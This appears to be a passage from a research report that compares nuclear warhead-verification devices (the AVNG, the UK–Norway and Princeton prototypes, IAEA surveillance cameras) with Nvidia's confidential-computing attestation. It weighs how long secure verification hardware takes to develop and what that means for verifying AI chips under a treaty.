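| December 1997 to November 2001 | 4 years | Experts agree on requirements, American laboratories build two prototypes, and the contract is negotiated |
| December 2001 to June 2005 | 3½ years | VNIIEF designs the system and makes the main parts |
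| June 2005 to June 2009 | 4 years | The laboratories wait for exports, prepare the plutonium sources, and assemble, test and demonstrate the system |

The project therefore spent about five years deciding what to build and arranging to build it. The next three and a half were mostly engineering, as far as the published papers show. The last four combined work, such as making the plutonium sources, with waiting, and the two are hard to separate.

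The American prototypes give some idea of how long the engineering alone might take. Budnikov and colleagues date the functional requirements for the second prototype to October 1999, and it was working ten months later. The system built from commercial parts took about three years. The AVNG took seven and a half years from the contract to the demonstration. The Americans had some advantage because they had just built a similar machine and had their own plutonium, whereas VNIIEF was building Russia's first system of this kind. Still, the comparison suggests that more than half of the AVNG's time was due to working across two countries, with their export rules, permits and budgets.

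Luke, who worked on the project at the Livermore weapons laboratory, judged that its timeframe was "much too long". Many people left over the years, and their replacements needed time to catch up. He recommends keeping development time to a minimum in any real agreement. According to a footnote, the engineers were not the only cause of the delays, because they were "at the mercy and pleasure of budgets and policy makers". The papers do not give the number of months lost to each cause.

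In the early years, the two teams met twice a year, held monthly conference calls and exchanged emails freely, so poor communication was not the main problem. Luke thinks they should have talked even more, but also that the narrow task helped them a great deal. They only had to check three facts about one material in one type of container.

Luke and Mayhew disagree about when joint work should start. Luke wants countries to do more research on their own and begin designing equipment together once an agreement has taken shape. An information barrier has to be designed for particular measurements, so Luke considers general research on "advanced information barriers" a waste of resources. Mayhew wants laboratories to keep cooperating whatever the political climate, because governments may lose interest before the equipment is ready, as they did in 2002.

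The dates favor Mayhew's argument about timing. If VNIIEF had received its contract in 1996 and worked at the same pace, it would have finished in about 2004, two years after the Trilateral Initiative ended. At the pace of the second American prototype, it would have finished years before the initiative ended. So an early start would not have been enough unless the work had also gone faster. Luke's point about specific measurements also matters for AI chips, because vendors release several generations of accelerators in seven and a half years. A feature designed around the details of one generation would be obsolete before rivals had finished testing it.

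### Readiness and spending since the AVNG

The AVNG did not give the United States a device ready for use in a treaty. In 2023, GAO reported on the plans of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the American nuclear weapons laboratories. NNSA divides its verification technologies into three groups. The "baseline" group is mostly proven equipment, such as the New START neutron detector. The "additional" group is mainly for confirming that a nuclear weapon is present by measuring the radiation it gives off. The "stretch" group adds methods that send neutrons or X-rays into the weapon.

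NNSA's plan applies the estimate of 5 to 10 more years to the stretch group, for which the agency had not yet chosen specific technologies. Summaries of the GAO review make the estimate seem more general. Officials expected some of the key devices in the additional group to be mature by 2025 and planned to test that group in an exercise in late 2024.

The AVNG would belong in the additional group. The nearest American equivalent in that group measures the mass of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. In July 2023, fourteen years after the AVNG demonstration at Sarov, NNSA still rated the American system's maturity as low, meaning a readiness level of 1 to 3 out of 9. The newer system also has to measure uranium, which explains some of the difference. The end of nearly all cooperation with Russian laboratories probably contributed too, because the only AVNG was in Russia.

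A second device in the group, which compares a weapon's radiation with a stored reference, had reached medium maturity. The reference stays encrypted, and the host holds the key. But officials told GAO that methods for protecting secret information were generally "still nascent", even though American engineers had demonstrated an information barrier in 1999.

It also took laboratories two campaigns, from 2011 to 2018, to test whether measurement devices were safe to use on weapons from the US stockpile. Staff said the work taught them how hard it would be to convince another country that the devices were safe.

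NNSA spent little on any of these technologies, and its spending varied a good deal. One office pays for early research and first prototypes, and another brings the technologies to maturity. GAO gives these figures for each fiscal year, in millions of dollars:

| Office | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early research and prototypes | 7.8 | 9.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 18.3 |
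| Bringing technologies to maturity | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Total | 11.7 | 13.2 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 12.9 | 23.7 |

Funding over the six years totalled about $70 million. Early research received almost nothing in 2019 and nothing in 2020. Luke had complained of this kind of interruption a decade earlier. NNSA's estimate of 5 to 10 years therefore comes from a programme with a small and unsteady budget, and is weak evidence of how fast a well-funded one could go.

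Some delays would remain even with more money. Officials told GAO that NNSA cannot finish developing a technology, or judge whether it is ready for a particular treaty, until negotiators have settled how inspectors would use it. New START has expired without a replacement, so those details remain unsettled.

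## Deliberately simple devices from the UK–Norway project and Princeton

Researchers in two projects built measuring devices that they hoped would be simple enough for both sides to check, because a device with fewer parts has fewer places to hide a means of cheating. Karpius and Williams, in *Designing minimum functionality AMS hardware*, complain that most earlier measuring systems treated authentication as an afterthought and had serious practical problems as a result. Britain and Norway began designing a simpler device together in 2007, and in 2017 two researchers connected with Princeton University presented one that used a 1970s processor. Both projects produced working prototypes within a few years, but no inspector has used either device under a treaty.

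### A nuclear power and a partner without weapons

In 2005, Britain offered to work on verification with a country that had no nuclear weapons. Norwegian experts reviewed Britain's existing studies. According to Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, the Norwegians advised choosing simple technology over complex, and familiar over unfamiliar. They also thought either side should be able to take the equipment apart completely to see how it worked.

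The two countries made contact in late 2006. Early the next year, four Norwegian laboratories met Britain's defence ministry and its Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds British warheads. VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation in London, joined as an independent observer.

No nuclear-armed state had worked in this way with one without nuclear weapons. To stay within the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the engineers used cobalt-60, a common radioactive source, in place of plutonium. The UK government explains that this let both teams discuss every technical problem freely. It also meant they put off the most sensitive measurements.

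The teams agreed on one design and each country built a copy, which the AVNG project had not done. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe a germanium detector connected to a light, battery-powered box of electronics. The box checked whether the gamma rays matched the declared material. Like the AVNG, it showed only a green or red light and then deleted the data.

The box consisted of separate modules made from standard commercial components. Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to swap any module for another, and could then take the original away to examine it. After a measurement, the inspector could examine every module except the one that had processed the data. That exception protected the host's secrets, but it also kept the inspector from examining the module where a cheating host would be most likely to hide something.

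### What the 2009 exercise tested

The device had its first field test in June 2009, the same month as the AVNG demonstration and about two and a half years after the countries first made contact. Norway played Torland, a nuclear-armed state that was dismantling a bomb. British staff played inspectors from Luvania, a state without nuclear weapons. The mock bomb contained cobalt-60, and the Norwegian team showed the inspectors a sealed container at agreed stages of the dismantlement. The inspectors used the device four times, and it gave the correct result each time.

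The exercise showed that the device worked in the field, but it did not test whether rivals could trust it. Torland supplied all the equipment inside the secure area, and the players assumed that both sides had already approved it. Under the agreed procedure, Torland's staff were supposed to take the measurements while the inspectors watched, but Cliff and colleagues report that the inspectors took all of them because of a misunderstanding. A simple device doesn't prevent that kind of mistake, which could have exposed secrets in a real weapons plant.

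Even when the electronics worked, a green light showed only that the container held cobalt-60, or in a real inspection plutonium, not that the material had come from a bomb. The partners called this the initialisation problem. Documents from the host about the weapon's history only partly solved it, because a host can forge them.

Another exercise, held in Britain in December 2010, had stricter security. The hosts would not describe how the weapon container was built and said little about the measurement room. The inspectors could not tell whether the hosts could fool the detector, so they never settled on a way to use it. Even a device that the inspector understands completely can give a misleading result if the host controls everything around it.

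### Adding plutonium made the device more complicated

In 2010 the partners said their device was not ready for deployment. They had noticed it becoming more complex and expected this to continue as they added functions. They wanted it to check the plutonium's grade and eventually its mass, as the AVNG did.

The UK-Norway Initiative (2012) reported in a presentation that a second jointly agreed system was completed in 2010. The following May, Høibråten (2011) reported in *NWS and NNWS* that a plutonium version was nearly finished. Like the AVNG, this version compared the amounts of plutonium-239 and plutonium-240.

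*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by the two countries, describes the tests that followed. In autumn 2012, the teams took the device to Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, and measured plutonium samples of hundreds of grams while inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, watched. The engineers then changed the analysis to make it more accurate and tested it in 2014 on internationally recognised reference samples.

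They also wrote the program in two languages, Ada and assembly code, to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. Ada is fairly easy for people to read, but a program called a compiler has to translate it into the processor's instructions, so the inspector has to trust the compiler as well. Assembly code is tedious to read but corresponds closely to those instructions.

In 2015, eight years after the research began, the partners still described the device as a research tool and said several factors would make it hard to use in practice. They recommended that countries design such equipment jointly, starting from a thorough specification of the data, analysis, hardware, software and conditions of use. Like Luke, they found that a device designed without a particular treaty in mind might not be readily usable under a real one, partly because the ways a host might cheat depend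 on the inspection procedures. They still thought general designs were useful for research.

Norwegian researchers later applied the method to used reactor fuel (Syed, Hustveit and colleagues, 2021, *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*).

The joint teams took about two years from starting research to a working prototype, while the AVNG took seven and a half years from contract to demonstration. Simplicity explains only part of the difference. Detecting cobalt-60 is much easier than measuring the mass of secret plutonium, and Britain and Norway are allies, so they never had to persuade a rival. They needed about three more years to reach plutonium tests.

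### Why Princeton chose an old processor

Alexander Glaser of Princeton thought the British–Norwegian device was still too complicated. In Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019), he says that people keep adding features until nobody fully understands the result. He also recalls that a Russian visitor to an American demonstration in the early 2000s said the test had proved only that the Americans could connect a green light to a battery.

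Glaser's own group had the same difficulty. In 2015 it built a cheap device from a modern electronics board, which *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* presents as a platform for other researchers to try out ideas, not as equipment for real inspections. The board ran Linux, and its manufacturer kept parts of the design private. Moritz Kütt and Glaser presented a different approach in Leipzig in December 2017 and described the finished prototype in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019). The prototype used an Apple IIe home computer with a 6502 processor.

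The table, based on figures that Kütt and Glaser collected, shows how far back they went for a processor. Clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes each second, is given in millions.

| Device | Processor | Clock speed (MHz) | Operating software |
|---|---|---|---|
| American six-attribute prototype | Intel 386SX and 486DX | 25 and 66 | ROM-DOS and Windows |
| UK–Norway device | Atmel ATmega2560 | 16 | Custom program |
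| Princeton's 2015 device | Xilinx Zynq-7010 | 866 | Linux |
| Princeton's 6502 device | MOS 6502 | 1 | Apple IIe's built-in software |

One argument for the 6502 is its limited capability. A hidden program needs memory and processing time, and a slow processor running a short program has little of either to spare. The measuring program takes up about 4,000 bytes, with less than 1,500 more for data, so an inspector could read all of it.

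The chip's age is another reason to trust it. To plant a useful back door, someone in the 1970s would have had to foresee that governments might use a chip for home computers to check warheads. The back door would also have had to work with software not yet written and go unnoticed for forty years. Kütt and Glaser reasonably consider this implausible.

Mass production helps too. The 6502's current manufacturer estimates that as many as ten billion may have been made, so an inspector could buy old ones from sellers the host had not chosen. So many people have used the chip that hobbyists have photographed its circuits, diagrammed them completely and built a working copy from individual transistors. The original design documents aren't available, but Kütt and Glaser doubt that anyone understands another processor as well at that level of detail.

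These arguments apply to a genuine old chip, and an inspector would still have to confirm that the chip is one. A state could put a new circuit in an old-looking package. Factories also still make the 6502, and a recently made one lacks the protection of age. Kütt and Glaser planned to look for ways to confirm a chip's age or origin, or to compare its circuits with the known design under an X-ray microscope, but had not yet done so.

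The rest of the device was newer. Kütt and Glaser designed two circuit cards for the Apple, one to power the detector and the other to turn its signals into numbers. They published the designs, but a host could still tamper with the cards. Even a trustworthy processor would not help if it received false numbers.

### What the 6502 device measured

Unlike the AVNG, the Princeton device compares an item's gamma rays with those of a trusted reference item, so it can use a cheaper detector and a shorter measurement. But the stored reference, or template, is secret if it comes from a real warhead. The two sides must also start with a warhead they both trust. They might choose one at random from a deployed missile.

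The detector is a sodium iodide crystal that gives off a flash of light when a gamma ray hits it, with brighter flashes for higher energies. The new card measures each flash, and the computer sorts it into one of 256 energy channels. Welding rods containing thorium, placed around the crystal, produce gamma rays of a known energy, which the program uses to correct the energy scale. After 262,144 flashes, which take two to three minutes at the rate expected in an inspection, the program merges the channels into 12 broad bands.

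If Mᵢ is the count in band i and Tᵢ is the count in the template, the program calculates

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ,

where the sum is over the 12 bands. For example, a band with 440 counts where the template has 400 adds 40²/400, or 4. A low total means that the item matches. Kütt and Glaser set the limit arbitrarily at 100, and in a real agreement the two sides would have to negotiate it. A higher limit would let more false items through, and a lower one would reject more genuine ones.

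They made the template from cobalt-60 and then tried to detect a small change, a weak caesium-137 source placed farther from the detector. The totals from 150 measurements of the original item were clearly separate from those from 150 measurements of the altered one. In another comparison, the device recorded a spectrum essentially as well as a modern commercial detector system.

A processor from the 1970s is therefore powerful enough for this job. However, the tests used small laboratory sources rather than plutonium or a warhead, the researchers knew which items were false, and nobody tried to imitate the template. The parts cost about $250. Glaser and Kütt called the device a proof of concept and invited others to simplify it further or defeat it.

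### From 4,237 transistors to 208 billion

The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, the tiny switches that make up a processor's circuits. Nvidia says its H100 accelerator has 80 billion and its later Blackwell chips have 208 billion. A Blackwell chip has about 49 million times as many transistors as a 6502. An inspector who checked one transistor a second would finish the 6502 in about 70 minutes and the Blackwell chip in about 6,600 years.

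Machines can compare images of circuits much faster than people can, so nobody would check a modern chip by hand. But an accelerator's features are also far too small for the kind of photography that revealed the 6502's circuits, and the inspector would need a trusted design to compare them with. Even a perfect match would show only that the factory had followed the design, not that the design had no hidden functions.

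It seems more realistic to leave the accelerator unchecked and put the trusted function in a small separate part, such as a simple processor beside it. That part would need many more transistors than a 6502 because it would have to handle data much faster and sign its reports cryptographically, but it could still be a tiny fraction of the accelerator's size. Its design could also stay the same while the accelerator changed every year, so inspectors would not have to start again with each generation.

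Only some of the Princeton argument applies to such a part. It could be small, well documented and available in large numbers, but a newly designed part would not be protected by age, because everyone involved in making it would know what it was for. It would also lack an independent source of information, because a processor beside an accelerator would have to rely on signals that pass through the host's hardware, whereas the Princeton detector responds to radiation from the item itself.

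## Surveillance cameras built for the International Atomic Energy Agency

Unlike the UK–Norway and Princeton devices, the IAEA's surveillance cameras are in daily use at nuclear sites around the world. The IAEA has over 1,400 of them. Commercial suppliers make them, partly from off-the-shelf components, so they are much closer to ordinary products than treaty prototypes like the AVNG are. Engineers had prototypes of the current model, the Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS), about two years after development began. Deploying it across the agency's sites took about ten more years.

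### What the cameras do at a nuclear site

Inspectors visit most sites only occasionally. On each visit they check the nuclear material against the operator's accounts, and the cameras must then show whether anything changes before the next visit. Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013) calls this continuity of knowledge. If the pictures show that nobody has moved a container of used fuel, inspectors may not need to measure its contents again. The agency also has more than 23,000 seals in place for the same purpose, and an electronic seal can trigger a camera to take a picture.

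An NGSS camera has a five-megapixel sensor and takes up to one picture a second. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012), the system keeps copies of each picture on a memory card in the camera, and on a second card and a pair of mirrored drives in a separate cabinet. The camera and the cabinet have their own batteries. Without them, the host could stop the recording by switching off the building's electricity.

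### How the system protects the pictures

The host also controls access to the camera between inspections, so inspectors need evidence that nobody has altered or replaced the pictures. The system provides this evidence in three steps.

1. The camera reduces the picture to a short string of data and signs the string with a private key that only this camera holds. A changed picture would produce a different string, and the signature would no longer fit.
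2. The camera encrypts the picture before storing it on the card, so that someone who steals the card cannot view it.
3. The inspectors' software decrypts the picture and uses the camera's public key to check the signature.

The signatures use DSA and the encryption uses AES with a 128-bit key. Both algorithms are published standards. The inspectorate signs a certificate confirming that each public key belongs to a particular camera, so it does not have to rely on the host to confirm it.

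All of this depends on keeping the private keys secret. The camera encrypts them with a master key, and its housing destroys keys if someone breaks in. An intruder could therefore stop a camera from working but would find it very hard to forge pictures from it. Disabling the camera would leave a gap in the inspectors' record, which the host would have to explain.

A valid signature shows which camera took a picture, but someone could still have put a photograph in front of the lens. The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, which sets out the agency's development plans, mentions three-dimensional cameras as one way to make surveillance data harder to fake. Older analogue cameras are also vulnerable because their signals travel along a cable before reaching the component that signs them. The agency added a function that sends a signal down this cable and analyses the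 reflections, which would change if someone cut into the cable.

Hosts also have security concerns. In December 2021, the IAEA and Iran agreed that the agency would reinstall cameras in a workshop at Karaj and give Iran a sample camera and technical information about it. Defence Online reports that Iranian security and judicial officials were to analyse the camera while agency inspectors watched. The Soviet Union had taken a similar precaution under the INF Treaty by buying one of the neutron detectors to study. So even a device in use around the world may have to pass a new examination if a suspicious host asks for one.

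### From project to authorised equipment

The IAEA relies mainly on its member states for new equipment. Their support programmes supply technology, money and experts, while the agency sets requirements and tests the results. Germany and the United States developed the Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS) together under this arrangement, working with commercial vendors.

*Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System* (Finker, Moeslinger and Rocchi, 2016) dates the technology to around 2007. The IAEA's *Research and Development Programme for Nuclear Verification 2008–2009* lists the new cameras as a project under the agency's Equipment Coordination Committee, with Martin Moeslinger as manager. Moeslinger was still in charge of the agency's surveillance plan in 2022, while the AVNG project lacked such continuity.

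The first prototypes were ready late in 2009. In *The ESARDA Working Group on Containment and Surveillance*, Gonçalves, Funk and Richter list design goals that included low power consumption, high reliability in harsh conditions and compatibility with the older cameras. The designers also wanted commercial, non-proprietary components where possible, so that the agency could maintain the system for longer. They put the camera and the parts critical to its security in one sealed unit.

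Before inspectors may rely on new equipment, the IAEA checks whether it meets its specification, works reliably, survives transport and suits inspectors working in nuclear facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International. This can take several stages, as it did for MIVS, an earlier video system. After the prototype stage, the IAEA chose a commercial supplier to make 16 units for field evaluation. The system then had to pass certification tests of its performance and reliability before the agency ordered production units.

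In a vulnerability assessment, specialists look for ways to defeat the equipment. A camera might run for years without a fault and still have a weakness that a host could exploit. The NGSS assessments had begun by 2010, while the engineers were still finishing the design. This probably saved time, since weaknesses are easier to fix before production than after installation.

Gonçalves and colleagues expected development to finish by the middle of 2010 and news about authorisation to follow late that year. The process seems to have taken longer. Finker and colleagues say that the cameras were first fielded in 2010, but they may have meant trials. Hadfi (2014), in *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)*, refers to more than five years of development and says the system had reached field implementation. The agency therefore probably authorised the system for routine inspections between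 late 2010 and October 2014.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| About 2007 | Development begins |
| Late 2009 | The first prototypes are ready |
| 2010 | Vulnerability assessments are under way, and the first cameras go into the field |
| October 2014 | The agency is replacing its older cameras |
| 2020 or later | The replacement is nearly complete |

Another recent IAEA instrument took about as long to reach authorisation. In 2016, the agency held a public contest to find a better viewer for the faint glow that used nuclear fuel produces under water. By January 2022, it had authorised the winning approach for one type of inspection and had five pre-production units in the field. Over five years, the agency's technology scouts identified more than 400 technologies but kept only about 5% of them for development.

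### Replacing 1,200 cameras

In 2014, Hadfi expected the agency to replace more than 1,200 cameras within four to five years, or roughly 240 to 300 a year, which would have completed the work by late 2019. It was still approaching completion when US laboratories described it in 2020 or later, nearly ten years after the initial development (Moore, Jenkins and colleagues, *Designing A Dynamic, Versatile Safeguards Surveillance Fleet With Modern Technology Advancements*). Counting from 2007, the whole process took at least 13 years.

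A factory could make 1,200 cameras much faster than this, so production probably did not limit the agency's pace. The agency had to install the new cameras in working nuclear plants, many of which had outdated wiring. It reused some of that wiring to save money, which created technical problems for engineers to solve. Inspectors also had to learn to install and adjust the cameras. For plants still under construction, the agency worked with operators and regulators on the wiring and other infrastructure that surveillance would need over the next half century, which is several times as long as one camera lasts.

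The unit that collects pictures from an NGSS camera can also work with the previous model, the DCM-14, which made it easier to replace the older equipment gradually. However, the agency had to maintain old and new systems together for years.

The software for reviewing the pictures changed even more slowly. Inspectors had been using a program written for the DCM-14, and the NGSS at first came with a modified version of it. Moeslinger, Smejkal and colleagues report in *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* that the old program had been in use for more than two decades and was increasingly hard to maintain. The agency finished the core of the replacement program in May 2021, more than 11 years after the first camera prototypes.

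Hadfi notes that independent assessors checked whether the supplier was reliable and its prices competitive, but does not give a price per camera. The agency's published budget gaps give some idea of the financial pressure. Across all nuclear verification, it could not fund €45.7 million of planned work in 2018–2019 and €69.1 million in 2022–2023.

### Keeping an old design in service

A camera that has to work for ten years or more will still be in use after many of its commercial parts are discontinued. Manufacturers stop making memory cards, batteries and processors when their larger customers stop buying them, and the agency buys too few to persuade them to continue. It can stock up on the old part, find a substitute or redesign the camera. Stocking up is the least disruptive choice because the design stays the same. The agency tried to build up larger stocks during the Covid-19 pandemic,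 when rechargeable batteries and solid-state storage became hard to get.

Changing a part is harder because earlier test results apply only to the equipment that was tested. A new memory card might work well in an office but fail under radiation, and a new processor might handle the secret keys less safely. The agency would have to repeat at least the tests that the change could affect. This may be quick for a small part, but if the camera's secure core were redesigned, the agency would have to recheck most of what the original vulnerability assessments had established.

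The cameras' memory cards caused trouble, as they are ordinary commercial products and neutrons from nuclear material can damage them. American researchers modelled how radiation affects the cameras, tested components and designed a small neutron shield for the cards. Support programmes were due to supply about 250 of these shields in early 2022, some 12 years after the first cameras went into the field.

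Added functions can need separate testing too. American specialists completed a vulnerability assessment of the cable-monitoring function in 2020. The agency then had to evaluate their findings and write software for inspectors to review the cable data routinely, work it expected to finish in mid-2023. The agency also authorised its new review program for use at headquarters first, and wanted more tests and features before inspectors used it on portable computers in the field.

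Germany has kept developing the NGSS through a long-term support task. Its engineers make changes that inspectors ask for, keep the cameras compatible with the agency's system of keys and certificates, and write firmware updates to fix problems found in acceptance tests and at working sites. A vendor that added a governance feature to an AI chip would have similar work for as long as inspectors relied on the chip, even after it stopped selling that model.

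### A supplier with one main customer

The supplier of these cameras sells mainly to an inspectorate, which wants trustworthy pictures above all and writes the requirements accordingly. If a tamper-proof housing makes the camera heavier or slower, the inspectorate can decide that the protection is worth it. A chip vendor, by contrast, could lose sales to a competitor if it gave up speed for an inspector's benefit.

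The agency can also keep a design unchanged for many years, which spreads out the cost and delay of testing. AI chips have a new generation every year. If testing and authorising each one took even three years, about the shortest time the NGSS record suggests for development and testing together, inspectors would always be approving chips that were several generations old. That strengthens the case for a separate trusted part that does not change with the accelerator.

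In other respects, a chip vendor has the advantage. Epoch AI counts about 14,000 times as many frontier AI chips as there are IAEA cameras, so the cost of security engineering would be divided among far more units. The vendor also has far more influence over its suppliers. Its customers install new chips for their own reasons, whereas the agency has to arrange access to a nuclear plant to replace a camera.

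The IAEA also chooses its own cameras, holds the certificates and sends its own staff to maintain the cameras, under agreements in which states have already accepted inspection. Inspectors of AI accelerators would probably have none of these advantages. The NGSS is therefore better evidence of how long it takes to build, test and maintain a secure device than of how long two rivals would need to agree on one.

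### The successor

Finker and colleagues were discussing a replacement for the NGSS in 2016, while the agency was still installing it. They expected the technology to become obsolete and thought the agency would need new cameras from 2025. The new cameras would have to work for at least ten years after installation and keep data secure against the threats of the 2030s. On that forecast, the last NGSS cameras would have been in use for only about five years when their replacements were due.

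The expected replacement date has since moved to after 2028, according to the agency's plan for 2022–2023. By then, the NGSS would be at least 18 years past its first use in the field. When it wrote the plan, the agency was still working out what users needed from the next system and had scheduled a workshop on the subject for late 2022. US laboratories had surveyed commercial imaging technology in 2020, looking for features such as modular construction and firmware updates that staff could install on site.

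*Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*, published by the IAEA in January 2026, lists new capabilities for future surveillance cameras among 17 top priorities that need outside support. These capabilities include sensors that do not depend on light and equipment that copes better with extreme climates. The agency's regular budget pays for inspections, but new technology depends heavily on voluntary contributions, and the agency describes its budgets as strained. Even if the agency keeps to its current schedule, the new cameras will come more than 12 years after the 2016 paper on requirements, whereas the NGSS went from the start of development to a prototype in about two years.

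## Confidential computing on Nvidia's data-centre chips

An IAEA camera signs its pictures so that inspectors can check where they came from. Nvidia's data-centre accelerators can sign reports about themselves in much the same way, but Nvidia built this function for businesses that rent computers and do not want the computers' owner to see their data. Chips with the necessary hardware went on sale in late 2022. Nvidia released the software for general use on single accelerators in early 2024, and was still extending the protection to larger groups of accelerators in 2026.

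The function is part of confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is working on it. Encryption already protects data in storage and on networks, but a processor normally has to decrypt data before using it, and whoever controls the machine can then read it. A bank might therefore hesitate to run an AI model on its customers' records in somebody else's data centre. Confidential computing is meant to let the bank use the machine without its owner being able to read the records.

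### Parts that Nvidia already had

Academic researchers were working on the problem several years before Nvidia had a product. A 2018 proposal called Graviton would have changed the part of a graphics processor that handles commands. Its designers could test it only by emulation because Nvidia's chips were closed to outsiders, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026). Other researchers tried to solve the problem without new hardware.

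Nvidia could change its own chips, and it already had some of the parts needed for confidential computing. Its graphics processors set aside a protected area of memory for playing films, so viewers could not copy the decoded pictures. Nvidia had also used cryptography to authenticate firmware since the V100, two generations before the H100. Its engineers combined existing parts into a partial version on Ampere, the generation in between, and some customers tried it in Microsoft's cloud. This version could keep data secret, but it could not hide the customer's program or prevent tampering.

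Full protection needed new hardware, which the engineers requested late in the development of the H100, the first chip in the Hopper generation. Other teams at Nvidia found a way to fit it in. A late request can evidently succeed when the company wants the result and the chip already has much of what the feature needs. Those teams would have less reason to spend time on a governance feature that customers had not asked for.

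### How a chip reports on itself

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how confidential computing works on Nvidia's chips, and Gu and colleagues give an independent account of the H100.

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret key into tiny fuses in the chip. Each chip has a different key, and Nvidia issues a certificate for the public key that goes with it.
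2. When the chip starts, it runs a short program that nobody can alter after manufacture. Each piece of firmware has to carry a valid signature from Nvidia before the chip will run it.
3. As an IAEA camera does with its pictures, the chip reduces its firmware and important settings to short strings, called hashes. It combines its secret key with some of these measurements to produce a second key, which it uses to sign reports.
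4. The accelerator and its driver, the software that controls it from the server's main processor, agree on temporary encryption keys. Data then travels between the two processors in encrypted form, and a firewall stops the machine's owner from reading the accelerator's protected memory.
5. The customer's software asks for an attestation report. It checks a chain of five certificates leading back to Nvidia, asks Nvidia's online service whether any have been revoked, and then checks the signature on the report. The report has room for 64 measurements, which the software compares with reference values that Nvidia publishes for each version of the firmware and driver.
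6. If everything matches, the customer can allow programs to run and send in secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model. At the end of the session, the system wipes the accelerator's memory and destroys the temporary keys.

Data inside the accelerator is not encrypted, because the chip has to calculate with it. The design relies on the firewall and the difficulty of getting inside the chip's packaging.

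The accelerator can't provide this protection alone. The customer's program starts on the server's main processor, in an isolated section called a confidential virtual machine. On Hopper systems, that processor comes from Intel or AMD and has its own attestation. Gu and colleagues cite many security flaws that researchers have found in both companies' versions and that the companies have had to fix with updates. An inspector who accepted Nvidia's part of the system would still have to examine Intel's or AMD's part.

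### What an inspector could learn from a report

Nvidia describes attestation as proof that the hardware is genuine and is running authentic Nvidia firmware. A valid attestation report also shows that the chip is in its protected mode. This would be useful to an inspector, since any later evidence from the chip is reliable only if its firmware has not been tampered with. But the report does not show how much computing the chip has done, or whether it was training a model, running one or doing unrelated work such as weather simulation.

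The protected mode even makes some of this harder to find out. In the full protected mode, Nvidia disables the accelerator's performance counters, which record how busy different parts of the chip have been, because they could reveal something about the customer's work. An inspector would want some of the same information, so confidentiality conflicts with inspection here, as it did with the plutonium devices' information barriers.

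Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically happening once, at start-up, which also limits the evidence. A report from Monday gives little evidence of what the chip did on Thursday, after the customer had loaded another program. The protected mode is also optional. A host could run permitted work on attested chips and forbidden work on others with the mode switched off. The reports from the first group would still be genuine, so inspectors would need some other way to count the chips.

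O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that verification might instead require trustworthy measurements of the amount of computing and the data used in training, and of how many accelerators a developer has connected by fast links. They also discuss reporting a chip's location, which an ordinary attestation report does not establish. They think some of these functions may need only new firmware or drivers that build on features such as signed start-up and confidential computing.

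For example, the host and the inspector could agree on a program that records the size of each training run. The host would load it in the confidential virtual machine, and the main processor's attestation would show that nobody had replaced it. The accelerator's attestation would show that the program was sending work to a genuine chip. The program could then sign a total without revealing the model or the data. This might not require changing the silicon, but engineers would have to prevent the host from mislabelling its work or dividing a large training run into many small ones. Both sides would also have to examine the program.

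A foreign inspector checking H100s would also need to trust Nvidia. Cloud customers already trust it enough to buy its chips. Nvidia puts the secret keys in the chips, signs the firmware, issues the certificates and publishes the reference values. The inspector would therefore depend on an American company for nearly every part of the check, unlike the IAEA with its cameras.

The chip would be difficult to examine independently. Gu and colleagues say the main obstacles to understanding it are the lack of public specifications, the closed software and the system's complexity. To work out what the chip's internal security processors did, they had to compare Nvidia's patents with its open-source drivers and watch the messages passing between components. In one case, Nvidia staff said in a talk that one processor produced attestation reports, while the company's patents described a different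 processor doing so. The researchers concluded that the difference did not matter for a customer, because both processors were inside the trusted part of the chip. It probably would matter to an inspector who had to authenticate that part.

Researchers have defeated protections of this kind when they had physical access to the machine. Nvidia says its design resists basic physical attacks, but Nertney and Mandakolathur place "sophisticated physical attacks" outside its scope. Gu and colleagues describe the same limit for the protections in the main processor, and add that such attacks on a modern accelerator are difficult and could easily ruin it. Excluding these attacks is sensible for a product sold to cloud customers, but a state with thousands of accelerators could accept ruining some of them.

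### The software came later than the silicon

Nvidia announced Hopper in March 2022. Edgeless Systems, which makes confidential-computing software, notes that the H100 reached the market late that year but that software support for confidential computing came only in July 2023. Nvidia offered this support as an early-access version. It formally released the feature in February 2024, about 15 months after the chips went on sale (Nvidia, 2024), and announced it publicly on 25 April, according to the list of posts in Nvidia's *Confidential Compute*.

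Customers who rented their accelerators had to wait longer. Hande (2024) announced in *General Availability* on 24 September 2024 that Microsoft's Azure cloud was offering confidential machines with H100s to all customers. Su called Azure the first cloud provider to do so in *Now in General Availability*. By then the H100 had been on sale for nearly two years, and Nvidia had announced its successor, Blackwell, six months earlier.

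The first release also covered much less than a large AI developer would need. Nvidia supported only one accelerator per confidential machine, and Hande recommended the Azure service for running, adjusting or training small to medium-sized models, such as the speech-recognition model Whisper. O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of the scale at which leading developers train, and a treaty on frontier AI would be concerned with training at that scale.

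| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | Nvidia announces Hopper |
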